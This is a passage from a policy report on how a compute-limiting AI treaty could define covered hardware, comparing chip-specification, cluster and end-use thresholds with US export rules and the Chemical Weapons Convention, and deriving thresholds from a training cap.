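Aarne and Petrie (2025) take a more favourable view of this history in *Part III* of a series on building treaty verification into AI chips. They accept that every technical threshold is imperfect but argue that one can still work. In their view, the October 2023 definition appears to have covered the relevant chips, because legal workarounds gave way to widespread smuggling. The spread of smuggling, which is an enforcement problem, suggests that buyers could no longer get the chips they wanted legally. Aarne and Petrie treat the US thresholds as a proof of concept and a starting point, but do not propose copying them into a treaty.

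This argument has some merit, because people do not usually pay extra and risk prosecution for a product if a legal one is just as good. The smuggling also seems to have been extensive. AIAIAI.FYI reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At the power consumption of an H100 cluster, that would be roughly 1.25 million H100s, although licensed sales may account for some of it. If buyers turn to the black market on this scale, the definition has plainly separated the chips they want most from the rest.

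The H20 is a problem for this argument. It was a legal workaround, designed for the 2023 rule and sold under it, and smuggling went on alongside it rather than replacing it. In April 2025, the month Aarne and Petrie published their report, the US government decided that the H20 was relevant enough to need a licence. The government later reversed that decision, which makes it weaker evidence, but officials had clearly stopped treating the 2023 threshold as the boundary of what mattered.

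How much the H20 counts against the definition depends on what the definition is for. Export controls are meant to keep a rival behind, and by that standard the 2023 rule achieved a good deal, because a Chinese developer has to buy seven chips in place of one. A treaty, however, is meant to keep everyone under an absolute cap. At half utilisation in FP8, 10,000 H20s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight days, against 28 hours for the same number of H100s. Either cluster could break MIRI's cap, but the 2023 definition would not cover any of the chips in the H20 cluster.

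Aarne and Petrie also answer the objection that better algorithms will let developers do more with uncovered hardware. They argue that those algorithms help the largest developers too, so whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use stronger AI to defend against weaker systems. Governing the frontier as it advances would then be enough. This argument works for an agreement that lets the frontier advance. A treaty with a fixed training cap stops it, so no law-abiding developer would be far enough ahead to provide the defence. Someone cheating with a warehouse of uncovered chips would only have to exceed the cap to have the most capable system in the world.

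These objections weaken their reading of the 2023 rule more than their practical advice. They suggest that the threshold for registering data-centre chips could be quite low, since a registry costs little to run and makes it easier to add stricter oversight later. A threshold of 1,600 TPP with no density test, for example, would have put the H20 on the register from its first day on sale, so officials who later changed their minds about it would at least have known where the chips were.

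### When the parties design their own chips

In the US case, one government writes the rule, its own companies make the chips, and the customers it worries about are abroad. The government can revise the rule at will, and it gains nothing when a Chinese company finds a workaround. In a treaty between chip-making states, each party helps write the definition that its own designers will work around. A government could quietly encourage a national champion to build a chip just below the threshold, with fast links to other chips, and install thousands of them without declaring any.

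China already has the skills to design such chips. Del Sozzo describes the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, although Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was about 5% of Nvidia's. Low output would limit how quickly China could build up a hidden stock, but a treaty that lasts for years must account for that output growing.

Companies might have less commercial reason to design chips below the threshold under a treaty than they do under current export controls. Export controls can shut a chip above the threshold out of the whole Chinese market, and a company will give up a lot of performance to avoid that. Under a treaty, a covered chip remains legal to make and sell, but its owner has to declare it and accept inspections. Most cloud companies would probably not buy seven times as many chips to avoid those requirements. The buyers who would are those with a strong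 reason to keep inspectors out, including militaries with secrets to protect and anyone planning to exceed the cap. Unlike the H20, a new chip just below the threshold with fast links and few ordinary customers would therefore be a warning sign.

Correcting a mistake in the threshold would be harder under a treaty than it was for the bureau, which answered to one government and still needed a year to close the A800 gap. A treaty body would need the consent of the state whose company had just released the new chip. Aarne and Petrie point out that no technical mechanism can stop a state with its own chip industry from producing uncontrolled chips above an agreed threshold, so the parties would have to keep renegotiating it.

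The parties could reduce that problem by reversing the default, much as the January 2026 rule does. They would exempt chips that are below the threshold and already on sale when the treaty is signed, and treat every new data-centre chip as covered until they agreed to exempt it. A state that wanted its new chip left off the register would then have to persuade the others, and the chip would remain under inspection during any delay.

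## Finding what the two metrics leave out

Covering new chips by default would give officials more time, but they would still have to judge which ones matter. TPP and performance density measure only a chip's peak arithmetic and the silicon it takes up. A useful AI chip also needs enough memory to hold a model, enough bandwidth to read that memory quickly, links to other chips, and software that makes good use of the hardware. Peak arithmetic is a reasonable guide to a chip's value for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It is a much worse guide to the chip's value for generating text, and for the kinds of training that depend on generated text.

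### Why generating text depends on memory bandwidth

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that training has adjusted, from memory. It also reads the key-value cache, which holds stored results for the earlier tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple upper limit for a single user:

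tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

Arithmetic speed does not appear in the formula. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs about one operation per byte it reads. According to *ThunderAgent* (2026), an A100 can perform 153 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. With one user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity is therefore idle.

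Pre-training avoids this problem because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it reads for all of them. Generating text for many users at once helps in the same way, but not enough for the chip to reach its arithmetic limit. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) calculates that a large DeepSeek-style model needs about 11 operations per byte when it serves 64 users, while an H100 working in 8-bit formats reaches that limit only at about 590. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found that average utilisation stayed well below 50% even with large batches of users.

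### The A100 and the L40S

The L40S, a data-centre GPU that Nvidia released after the A100, scores higher than the A100 on both metrics. *Introducing Cluster Efficiency to LLM Serving* (Jiang, Glušac and colleagues, 2026) lists its dense 8-bit speed as 733 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 733 × 8 = 5,864, or 17% more than the A100's 4,992. Its die, which has the same design as the RTX 4090's, measures 608 mm², so its density is about 9.6, compared with 6.0 for the A100.

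For generating text, the order reverses. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) timed several chips as they ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, for one user. The weights take up 16.06 GB, and the cache for a context of 2,048 tokens adds 0.27 GB, so each token requires the chip to read 16.33 GB. Dividing by the memory bandwidth gives the shortest possible time per token:

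A100: 16.33 GB ÷ 2,039 GB/s = 8.0 milliseconds

L40S: 16.33 GB ÷ 864 GB/s = 18.9 milliseconds

The arithmetic for one token, about 16 billion operations, would take either chip only about 0.05 milliseconds. The measured times are longer than these minimums but keep the same order:

| | A100 | L40S | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 5,864 | 15,824 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2,039 | 864 | 3,350 |
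| Minimum time per token (ms) | 8.0 | 18.9 | 4.9 |
| Measured time per token (ms) | 19.3 | 26.5 | 16.1 |
| Measured tokens per second | 52 | 38 | 62 |

The A100 generates text 37% faster than the L40S despite its lower TPP. The H100 has more than three times the A100's TPP but is only 20% faster on this task. TPP will probably become a worse guide to text generation speed over time, because arithmetic has been improving faster than memory. *AI Hardware Accelerators* reports that arithmetic performance rose roughly sevenfold from the A100 to the B200, while memory bandwidth rose roughly fourfold.

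### What software does to the ratings

Memory bandwidth does not explain everything in the table either. The H100 took more than three times its minimum time, while the L40S took only 1.4 times its own. Chen attributes much of the H100's extra time to software. To generate a token, the host computer must start many small programs one by one, and starting them takes about as long on a fast chip as on a slow one. When Chen recorded the sequence once and replayed it as a unit, the H100 sped up by 26% and the much slower L4 by 3%.

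Better software can matter more than a new chip. Chen ran another model, with its weights compressed to 4 bits, on the L4. The model took 45.2 milliseconds per token with one software package and 17.4 with another. Any rating based on the data sheet would have been the same for both runs because they used the same hardware.

Other measurements also suggest that TPP and bandwidth leave something out. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), an L40S matched or beat an H100 on four of five 32-bit operations used in generation, although the H100 has more than twice the bandwidth and nearly three times the TPP. The H100 has so many processing blocks that these small tasks left many of them idle. *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) reports that a setup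 using the BI-V150 accelerator initially generated more text than one using the A910X, which has over three times the arithmetic speed and more than twice the bandwidth. That test compared configured systems, so the result may not hold between individual chips.

It makes more sense to keep peak ratings and add ratings for the parts of the chip that TPP ignores than to switch to measured output. A peak rating sets a ceiling that new software cannot raise. Measured output can rise after a chip is sold because software improves, and a government planning to cheat could submit a chip for testing with poor software and install better software later.

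### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes this matter for training as well as for running finished models. A model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this method heavily to improve reasoning. The weight updates need fast arithmetic, much like pre-training, but the model has to generate the answers one token at a time.

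In *CTRL*, Yang, Li and Wen (2026) measured the two phases on H100s and found that the chips' matrix units were active 10% of the time during generation and 56% during the updates. Generation took between 32% and 71% of each training step, depending on the task. Its share tends to rise with the length of the answers. *SortedRL* (2026) puts the share at up to 70% when answers can reach 16,000 tokens. In *History Rhymes* (2025), it was 84% to 91% at that length and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or longer.

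Developers can also run the two phases on separate groups of chips. Li and colleagues describe systems in which the chips that generate text are spread across several clusters and come from different manufacturers. Cost figures in *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) imply that an H20, which has 15% of an H800's TPP, generates text about 95% as fast but performs the updates only 11% as fast.

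A threshold based on arithmetic alone could therefore miss most of the chips in a reinforcement-learning project. A state could generate the answers on uncovered chips in one building and send them to a smaller group of fast chips in another. The training cap would not reveal much either, because it counts FLOP, and generation uses relatively few for the chip time it takes. If generation takes 70% of the chip time and the updates take 30%, generation accounts for less than a third of the arithmetic at the activity rates from *CTRL*.

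How much this matters depends on what the treaty limits. If it limits only pre-training, TPP is a sensible main test because a cheater still needs a lot of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning would also start from a model produced by a capped run. But developers have been getting large improvements from the later stages of training, and a treaty meant to restrain those stages needs to account for memory.

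### Memory capacity and links

A model that does not fit in one chip's memory has to be split among several. In 16-bit form, a 70-billion-weight model takes up about 141 GB, more than an H100's 80 GB. Training takes more memory than running the model. Yang and colleagues count 16 bytes per weight for the training state, which comes to 1,120 GB for 70 billion weights. That would fill the memory of 14 H100s or 35 RTX 5090 gaming cards before the chips stored any intermediate results.

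Memory capacity also limits how many users a group of chips can serve, but how engineers divide the model across them can matter more than the hardware. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running one large model could hold about 70 conversations at once with one arrangement and about 644 with another.

When a model is split across several chips, the chips must constantly exchange results. Jiang and colleagues tested how much the speed of the links between chips matters, using a machine made of Tenstorrent's relatively cheap Blackhole chips. With the machine's own fast links, eight chips processed a long prompt 5.8 times as fast as one. When they imitated ordinary network connections between the same chips, the gain fell to 2.2 times. Across larger models, slow links cut output by 23.5% to 67.4%.

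These results cover running models, and developers can adapt training to slower links, as DeepSeek did with the H800. But the results still show why a per-chip rating can mislead. Eight modest chips may work almost like one large chip or sit idle most of the time, and their TPP is the same in both cases.

### Hardware that a TPP or density line may miss

Some of the hardware outside a typical threshold is harmless, and some of it only looks harmless on the two metrics.

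**CPUs with AI units.** Designers have been adding matrix-multiplication circuits to CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers and servers. CSET found that some CPUs have reached the US export thresholds as a result. It reviewed more than 900 AI chip products and concluded that three Tachyum Prodigy CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip may need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appear to need only an expedited licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security probably did not intend to cover CPUs, since it left them off its list of chip types for these controls but named them in a broader control that it updated at the same time.

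CPU data sheets rarely give the operations per second needed to calculate TPP, so CSET multiplies the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. A 64-core CPU could complete 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle, in line with recent Xeons. At 2.9 billion cycles per second, it would reach 380 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 3,040. At 1.9 billion, its TPP would be only about 1,990. Manufacturers advertise both a base clock and a faster boost clock for the same CPU, and CSET points out that the bureau has not said which one counts. If this CPU had 1,000 mm² of silicon, the US rules would cover it only if the boost clock counted.

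Negotiators would have to settle this and decide whether a treaty should cover these CPUs at all. CSET knew of CPUs running AI models but not of much training on them, and registering them would bring in many servers that do ordinary work. Manufacturers could also disable the matrix circuits to avoid coverage. Intel once disabled a different set of AI-related instructions on its Alder Lake CPUs, first through software and later by physically altering the chip. A treaty should accept only the physical method, because an owner might be able to reverse a software change.

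The RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, has a TPP of 838 × 8 = 6,704, about a third more than the A100's. Baker and colleagues avoid defining large-scale computing by today's leading chips because one year's industrial hardware may be a later year's consumer hardware. Exempting gaming products would leave out capable chips. Yang and colleagues, for example, ran reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-weight model with just four RTX 4090s.

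**FPGAs** are chips whose circuits the owner can rearrange after purchase. AMD's Alveo U280 has a TPP of only about 200 and a memory bandwidth of 460 GB/s, both far below any likely threshold. However, an FPGA's peak rating is less certain than that of other chips because the owner chooses the circuits.

*Bench360* (2025) lists the A10, an older Nvidia accelerator, at 125 trillion dense FP16 operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,000. Its die is 628 mm², so its performance density is 3.18, just below the 3.2 at which the US rules would cover it.

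Many scientific supercomputers use chips designed for high-precision arithmetic, which can have low TPPs. The Fujitsu A64FX in Japan's Fugaku has a TPP of about 216, but Fugaku contains nearly 159,000 of them, and their combined peak performance equals that of about 2,200 H100s. A cluster threshold would easily cover Fugaku even though a chip threshold would miss it.

### Adding tests for memory and links

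The United States has already added memory bandwidth to TPP in its January 2026 licensing rule. A treaty could do something similar, or add tests for capacity and links. The levels below are only examples, chosen to show where each test would draw the line:

| Added test | Example level | What it would catch | What it would wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2,000 GB/s | Chips with modest arithmetic but fast memory, such as the H20 | Future gaming GPUs, and almost any modern processor if caches count |
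| Memory capacity | 80 GB | Chips that can hold a large model or serve many users | Ordinary servers, if memory outside the chip package counts |
| Interconnect | 400 GB/s in each direction | Modest chips that can work together as one large machine | Network switch chips, which move data but do little AI arithmetic |

Memory bandwidth is the most useful addition, because it most limits generation and therefore much of reinforcement learning. A threshold of 2,000 GB/s would need regular review. The RTX 4090 has 1,008 GB/s and the RTX 5090 has 1,792 GB/s, so the next gaming card would exceed the threshold if bandwidth rose another 12%. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 GB/s would include both cards but still miss the L40S, which has 864 GB/s.

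Drafters would also have to specify which memory counts. Most AI chips keep a model in separate memory stacks, but some chips designed for generation keep it in small, very fast memory on the processor itself. *Evaluating Inference Compute for Generative AI* (2026) lists Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU at about 150,000 GB/s with only 0.5 GB of memory per chip. A test that ignored on-chip memory would miss this chip, but counting all on-chip memory would bring in ordinary processors, because their caches are also very fast. Drafters could count the memory from which the chip normally reads the model's weights, though inspectors would then need to know how the owner uses the chip.

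Such chips also show why bandwidth can exaggerate a chip's value. *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (2026) describes a rack of 72 older Groq cards, each with about 24 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The whole rack has only 15.4 GiB of memory, so a model with 7 billion weights is nearly the largest that fits.

A memory capacity test would be easier to get around. Yang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 24 GB gaming cards by keeping most of the training state in the host computer's memory and sending the model to each card one layer at a time. If a treaty counted only the memory attached to the accelerator, a developer could use the same technique with chips below the limit, though training would be slower. If it also counted the host's memory, it would cover ordinary servers.

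The 2022 chip rule was weak because it covered only chips with both fast links and a high TPP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in 2025, had the same weakness in its reporting rule for large clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes that rule as applying only to clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. An operator with slower networking would not have had to report a cluster under the rule, whatever its computing speed.

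Any added test should therefore be an alternative to TPP, so that a chip is covered if it passes either one. Drafters could require a minimum TPP of perhaps 500 for the memory and interconnect tests, to keep out network switches and other devices that can do almost no AI arithmetic. A designer would have to give up a great deal of performance to fall below that. The minimum would also exclude the A64FX, which a cluster threshold handles better.

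Restricting links may be more useful than using them to classify chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast internal links but an outside connection too slow for training updates. A group could still send and receive text, so its owner could run a finished model on it. The restriction would hinder pre-training across many groups more than it would hinder reinforcement learning, because a group that generates answers sends out only text. But that group would still have to receive new weights regularly, which a slow enough connection would make difficult for a large model.

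## Choosing between chip specifications, clusters and end uses

Even a chip definition with good tests for memory and links describes only one chip at a time. A forbidden training run uses many chips for a particular job, and a data sheet doesn't show how many chips someone owns or what they use them for. Drafters could instead define which clusters or end uses the treaty covers. The choice affects who has to prove what, and what an inspector can check on a visit.

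### Defining the chip

A specification-based definition covers hardware according to its measurable properties, and 3A090 is the obvious model. The manufacturer does most of the proving, once per product. After Nvidia has established that the H100 has a TPP of 15,824, nobody needs to rate each H100 separately. Owners only have to declare how many they have and where. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the declaration and send a few chips to a laboratory if they suspect false labels. They never need to see what the chips are computing, so militaries and companies with secrets would probably find this definition the easiest to accept. It is also the only approach that works for chips that haven't been installed yet.

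A chip-specification threshold invites designs that fall just below it. Its other main weakness is that it ignores quantity. 3A090 covers a single RTX 4090 in a home computer but not 10,000 H20s in a warehouse, which together match the total processing performance (TPP) of about 1,500 H100s. Moving the TPP threshold cannot fix this, because any threshold low enough to cover the H20 also covers the RTX 4090. Exempting gaming cards would separate the two, but someone would then have to judge what each card is for.

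### Defining the cluster

MIRI's draft agreement bases its threshold on the total computing speed of a group of chips. Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing speed. They chose 16 because a cluster that small would take years to reach the training cap. The draft rounds the H100's TPP up to 15,840, so the limit is a combined TPP of 253,440. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), or if they are networked to work on a job together.

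The draft's examples of hardware it would cover include Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 rack, every supercomputer, and three servers with eight H100s each in one building. Two such servers would be exactly at the limit and would not be covered.

The draft does not count memory. According to its commentary, high-bandwidth memory matters in training, but less than operations per second. This favours chips with a lot of memory and relatively few operations per second. An H20 has 96 GB of memory, so a group of 107 H20s holds as much as 128 H100s but stays just under the limit.

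No sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, and owners can repurpose hardware that nobody designed for AI. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the combined speed of a group of chips. According to the draft's commentary, the group is covered if its chips could be set up to train or run AI and it is above the limit. A large enough group of gaming GPUs therefore counts, whether or not they are "really" AI chips. However, the definition still begins with a set of "AI chips", a term the drafters leave to an unwritten annex, so the owner of a thousand server CPUs with matrix units could claim that the rule does not apply.

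The owner of a small group of chips has to show that the group is separate from other small groups, which is harder than showing how many chips it contains. Inspectors can count chips, trace cables and read the ratings on network switches, but they cannot easily tell whether encrypted traffic leaving a building is part of a joint training run.

Separate sites can train a model together even over a slow link. Sending the 141 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight model over a 10 Gbit/s connection takes a little under two minutes, so sites that exchanged weights once an hour would spend only about 3% of their time on transfers. Exchanging results so rarely makes training less efficient, but probably not enough to stop a determined government. Sixteen H100s also have just enough memory to hold the training state of a model that size. A hundred such groups training together from separate buildings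 would be illegal under the joint-work test, but an inspector visiting one building would see what looked like a group too small to be covered.

The definition can also cover chips whose owners have nothing to do with one another. Forty-eight RTX 4090s exceed the limit, and the draft treats servers in one building as being in the same place, so read literally it covers an apartment block where 48 residents each have one in a gaming PC. The 25 Gbit/s test has a similar problem because it adds connections together, and 26 office computers with ordinary 1 Gbit/s connections could exceed that total. The commentary describes 25 Gbit/s as faster than internet connections outside data centres, which suggests that the drafters had a single connection in mind. Drafters could fix most of this by adding up only the chips that one owner controls, while keeping the joint-work test for everyone.

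### Defining the use

An end-use-based definition covers hardware because of its actual or intended use. This comes closest to the purpose of a compute treaty, which would prohibit certain training runs rather than chips themselves. US export rules contain several versions of this approach, which differ a lot in what they require anyone to prove.

Under 3A090, whether a chip is "designed or marketed for use in a datacenter" depends on the seller's intentions, regardless of how the buyer uses it. A data centre filled with 5,000 RTX 4080s would have the combined TPP of nearly 1,000 H100s, yet each card would still be exempt as a gaming product. Under a treaty between chip-making states, a government could ask its own manufacturer to label an AI chip as a gaming product. A test of what the chip could do in a data centre would be harder to evade than a test of how the company advertises it.

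US rules also define a supercomputer, by performance within a volume. The 2022 export rule set the level at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in FP64, or twice that in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is room for about 400 racks. An exporter who knows that a chip will go into such a machine in China can need a licence even if the chip is well below the 3A090 thresholds. Inspectors can check whether a cluster meets the definition by reviewing an equipment list and measuring the room. But the definition counts the number formats that matter for scientific simulation and leaves out the shorter ones that AI developers use. About 1,500 H100s reach the FP64 level. The H800 is nearly as good for training AI but much slower in FP64, so it would take roughly 3,000 of them to qualify, through FP32. An operator could also avoid the definition by spreading the racks across a larger hall, so that no 41,600 cubic feet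 contained enough of them.

The November 2026 rule on remote access comes closer to regulating use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from getting around shipment restrictions by using chips in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the current US administration's term for AI in general.) An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask, because US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge.

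According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters and data centres must investigate who owns their customers. This duty continues after the sale. If a data centre later takes on a Chinese customer above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if no chips have moved. Officials can check all this from contracts, customer accounts and company registers, without looking at the computing.

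The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. Companies can run these systems on the same chips as language models, so a customer could rent chips for recommendations and train something else. Detecting this would require access to the software or its logs.

The limit of 12 million TPP, equivalent to 758 H100s, applies to one data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to assess whether officials would count them together, and whether to separate computing for Chinese customers from the rest. On this description, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unlinked data centres without reaching the limit. The limit would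 also be far too high for a treaty with MIRI's cap, since 758 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days at half utilisation in FP8.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention combines use and specification

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best-developed mixture of the two approaches. Because some toxic chemicals also have legitimate industrial uses, the convention treats any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the "types and quantities" fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

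Because the criterion names no substances, it also covers those that nobody has listed or invented yet. Novichok nerve agents were not on the convention's lists when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but the attack was still a violation. The member states added these agents to the lists the following year. Using chlorine as a weapon is also illegal, although it is too common in industry to be listed.

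A criterion based on intention does not tell inspectors which factories to visit. For that, the convention has three lists, called schedules, with quantities attached:

| Schedule | Example | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1: few peaceful uses | Sarin, a nerve agent | A state may hold at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| 2: some peaceful uses | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | Declaration above 1 tonne a year, routine inspection above 10 tonnes |
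| 3: large-scale industrial uses | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, routine inspection above 200 tonnes |

The Schedule 2 limits are lower for a few of the more dangerous chemicals. Plants that make large amounts of certain unlisted chemicals must also be declared, because they could switch to making more dangerous ones.

A compute treaty could copy this structure fairly closely. It would cover any hardware used for a forbidden training run, whatever the hardware's rating. Lists of chips would determine who has to declare what, with thresholds set in total TPP instead of tonnes. Owners would have to declare a few dozen top accelerators, but gaming cards only at a much higher total TPP.

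Declarations and occasional visits would provide less assurance about chips than about chemicals. A factory that switches from pesticides to nerve agents usually needs to change its equipment and leaves traces that inspectors can sample, whereas a data centre can switch from answering users' questions to training a new model by loading different software. The larger data centres would therefore need continuous monitoring.

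Enforcing the general purpose criterion against unlisted chemicals also depends heavily on challenge inspections, which one state requests when it suspects another of a violation. No state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. MIRI's draft borrows this mechanism, but governments may not use it any more readily for computers. The phrase "types and quantities" may be more useful in practice, because it lets inspectors ask about numbers rather than intentions. For example, an inspector can reasonably ask why a hospital has 2,000 accelerators.

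### Allowances for small holders

The US government has tried to set something like a tonnage threshold for chips. Its January 2025 rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have created a tiered licensing system for most of the world. One exception, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, let each recipient outside China and other embargoed destinations receive advanced chips with up to 26.9 million total processing performance (TPP) per calendar year without a licence. That equals about 1,700 H100s, at 15,824 TPP each.

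Much of the system depended on the buyer's honesty, because an exporter could not see what other exporters had already shipped. The buyer had to certify that it had not used up its allowance, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the bureau within 30 days after the shipment. The exporter also had to notify the bureau before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. The rule counted all shipments against the ultimate parent company's allowance, so a firm could not claim a new allowance for every subsidiary.

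A treaty could use allowances to spare small owners from inspections, but it would need to change the US design. The US allowance renewed every year, so one company could have built up 8,500 H100s in five years. A treaty needs to limit the total an owner holds, because old chips can still train models. The US total also included only chips that met the 3A090.a parameters, so a company could have added any number of slower ones. One year's allowance of 1,700 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week, so the allowance would have to be far smaller under MIRI's cap.

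Nobody knows how well the allowance would have worked, because the government never enforced the rule. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied countries, it announced that it would not do so, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier one. The protests also suggest a difficulty for treaty negotiators, since governments will compare their allowances and may care more about their rank than about the size of their own allowance.

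### 500 gaming GPUs in a university building

Suppose a university has 500 gaming PCs in the teaching rooms and offices of one building. The result depends on the definition and, in one case, on which card the university happened to buy:

| Definition | 500 RTX 4090s | 500 RTX 4080s |
|---|---|---|
| Chip specification (3A090) | All covered | None covered |
| MIRI cluster (over 253,440 TPP) | Covered, at 2.64 million | Covered, at 1.56 million |
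| US supercomputer (2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in FP32) | Not covered, at about 0.4 × 10¹⁷ | Not covered, at about 0.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Designed or marketed for data centres | Not covered | Not covered |
| Used for forbidden training | Depends on the work | Depends on the work |

Under the chip specification, the university would have to register every RTX 4090, including one that a professor uses to edit videos. It would not have to register any of the slower RTX 4080s, even if it had 500 of them, with the combined TPP of about 99 H100s. An inspector could tell which cards must be registered by reading their labels, but would learn nothing about the risk.

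The cluster definition covers the building with either card, by a wide margin. MIRI's draft requires covered clusters to be in declared, monitored facilities, and moving the PCs to one would leave the students without a teaching lab. The university could spread its RTX 4090s over 11 buildings, with at most 47 in each, but they would still count as one cluster if the campus network connected them at more than 25 Gbit/s in total, as many campus networks would.

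An end-use definition gives the most sensible answer if the inspector can find out what the machines do. Architecture students might use a teaching department's 500 computers for rendering during the day, while a researcher uses them at night to train a model. To detect this, the inspector would need the job logs or software on the department's computers. The "types and quantities" test needs neither and still gives a partial answer. Five hundred cards at 500 desks are consistent with teaching, but the department would have to explain why the same cards were in basement racks with fast switches.

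The risk is real, because 500 RTX 4090s running as efficiently as they would in a data centre would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 70 days. On an office network they would take far longer, and students would notice that their computers were always busy. A reasonable treaty might let the university leave the computers where they are if it declared the building, kept the links between rooms slow and accepted an occasional check of its logs.

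### When to combine definitions

Some treaties could use a single definition. A chip specification would be enough for an agreement that only restricted the production and export of chips, because factories and customs officers handle chips before anyone has connected or used them. A cluster definition would be enough for one that only limited activity in a few very large data centres. An end-use definition is hard to rely on alone, because inspectors cannot examine how hardware is used unless they know where it is.

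If a treaty caps training everywhere, the hardware it must cover depends on the level of the cap. At half utilisation, 500 RTX 4080s, which 3A090 does not cover, would reach MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. A treaty with a cap that low needs a cluster definition as well as a chip definition. With a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, the same cards would need more than 300 years. A cheater would need so many unlisted chips that a list of the best accelerators might be nearly enough, at least until ordinary hardware improved.

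Where combining the definitions is worthwhile, each should be used for the duty it suits. The chip specification can determine which chips must be registered, since registration is cheap and starts at the factory. The cluster definition can determine which sites inspectors monitor, and a general purpose criterion can extend the ban on forbidden training to all hardware. A chip or site should fall under the treaty if it meets any one of the definitions, because requiring it to meet all of them would repeat the mistake of the 2022 chip rule.

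For exemptions, by contrast, a long list of conditions makes the treaty stronger. The Bureau of Industry and Security took this approach in the case-by-case review it introduced in January 2026. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists conditions on use in addition to the limits on TPP, memory bandwidth and export volume. The exporter must confirm that the chips will not go to restricted military users, and describe how the buyer will prevent unauthorised remote access. If an applicant fails any condition, the presumption of refusal applies again. A treaty could similarly exempt a university's gaming cards if they stayed below a total allowance, the links between them were slow, and inspectors had access to the logs. If the university installed faster links or closed its logs, it would lose the exemption, and inspectors would treat the building like any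 other cluster.

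## Deriving the threshold from a cap on training compute

Every definition so far needs a numerical threshold, and for a chip specification, drafters can calculate it from the training cap. They estimate how many undeclared chips a violator could gather and how long it would run them, then set the threshold low enough that those chips could not reach the cap in that time. The main difficulty is choosing the inputs, several of which are uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

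### From a training cap to a TPP

Rearranging the earlier formula for the length of a run gives the speed that each chip would need to reach the cap:

P = C ÷ (N × u × T)

P is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, C is the cap in FLOP, N is the number of undeclared chips, u is utilisation and T is the length of the run in seconds. If P is an FP16 speed, dividing it by a trillion and multiplying by 16 gives the TPP.

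Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP and a violator could run 10,000 undeclared chips for a year (31.5 million seconds) at 30% utilisation. Dividing 10²⁶ by 10,000 × 0.3 × 3.15 × 10⁷ gives about 1.06 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, which is a TPP of about 17,000. The H100's TPP is slightly lower, at 15,824, so a treaty with this cap could leave H100s off the register if nobody could secretly gather more than 10,000 of them.

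The table repeats the calculation for other caps and numbers of chips, with the same one-year run, 30% utilisation and FP16:

| Training cap (FLOP) | 1,000 undeclared chips | 10,000 undeclared chips | 100,000 undeclared chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,700 | 170 | 17 |
| 10²⁵ | 17,000 | 1,700 | 170 |
| 10²⁶ | 170,000 | 17,000 | 1,700 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.7 million | 170,000 | 17,000 |

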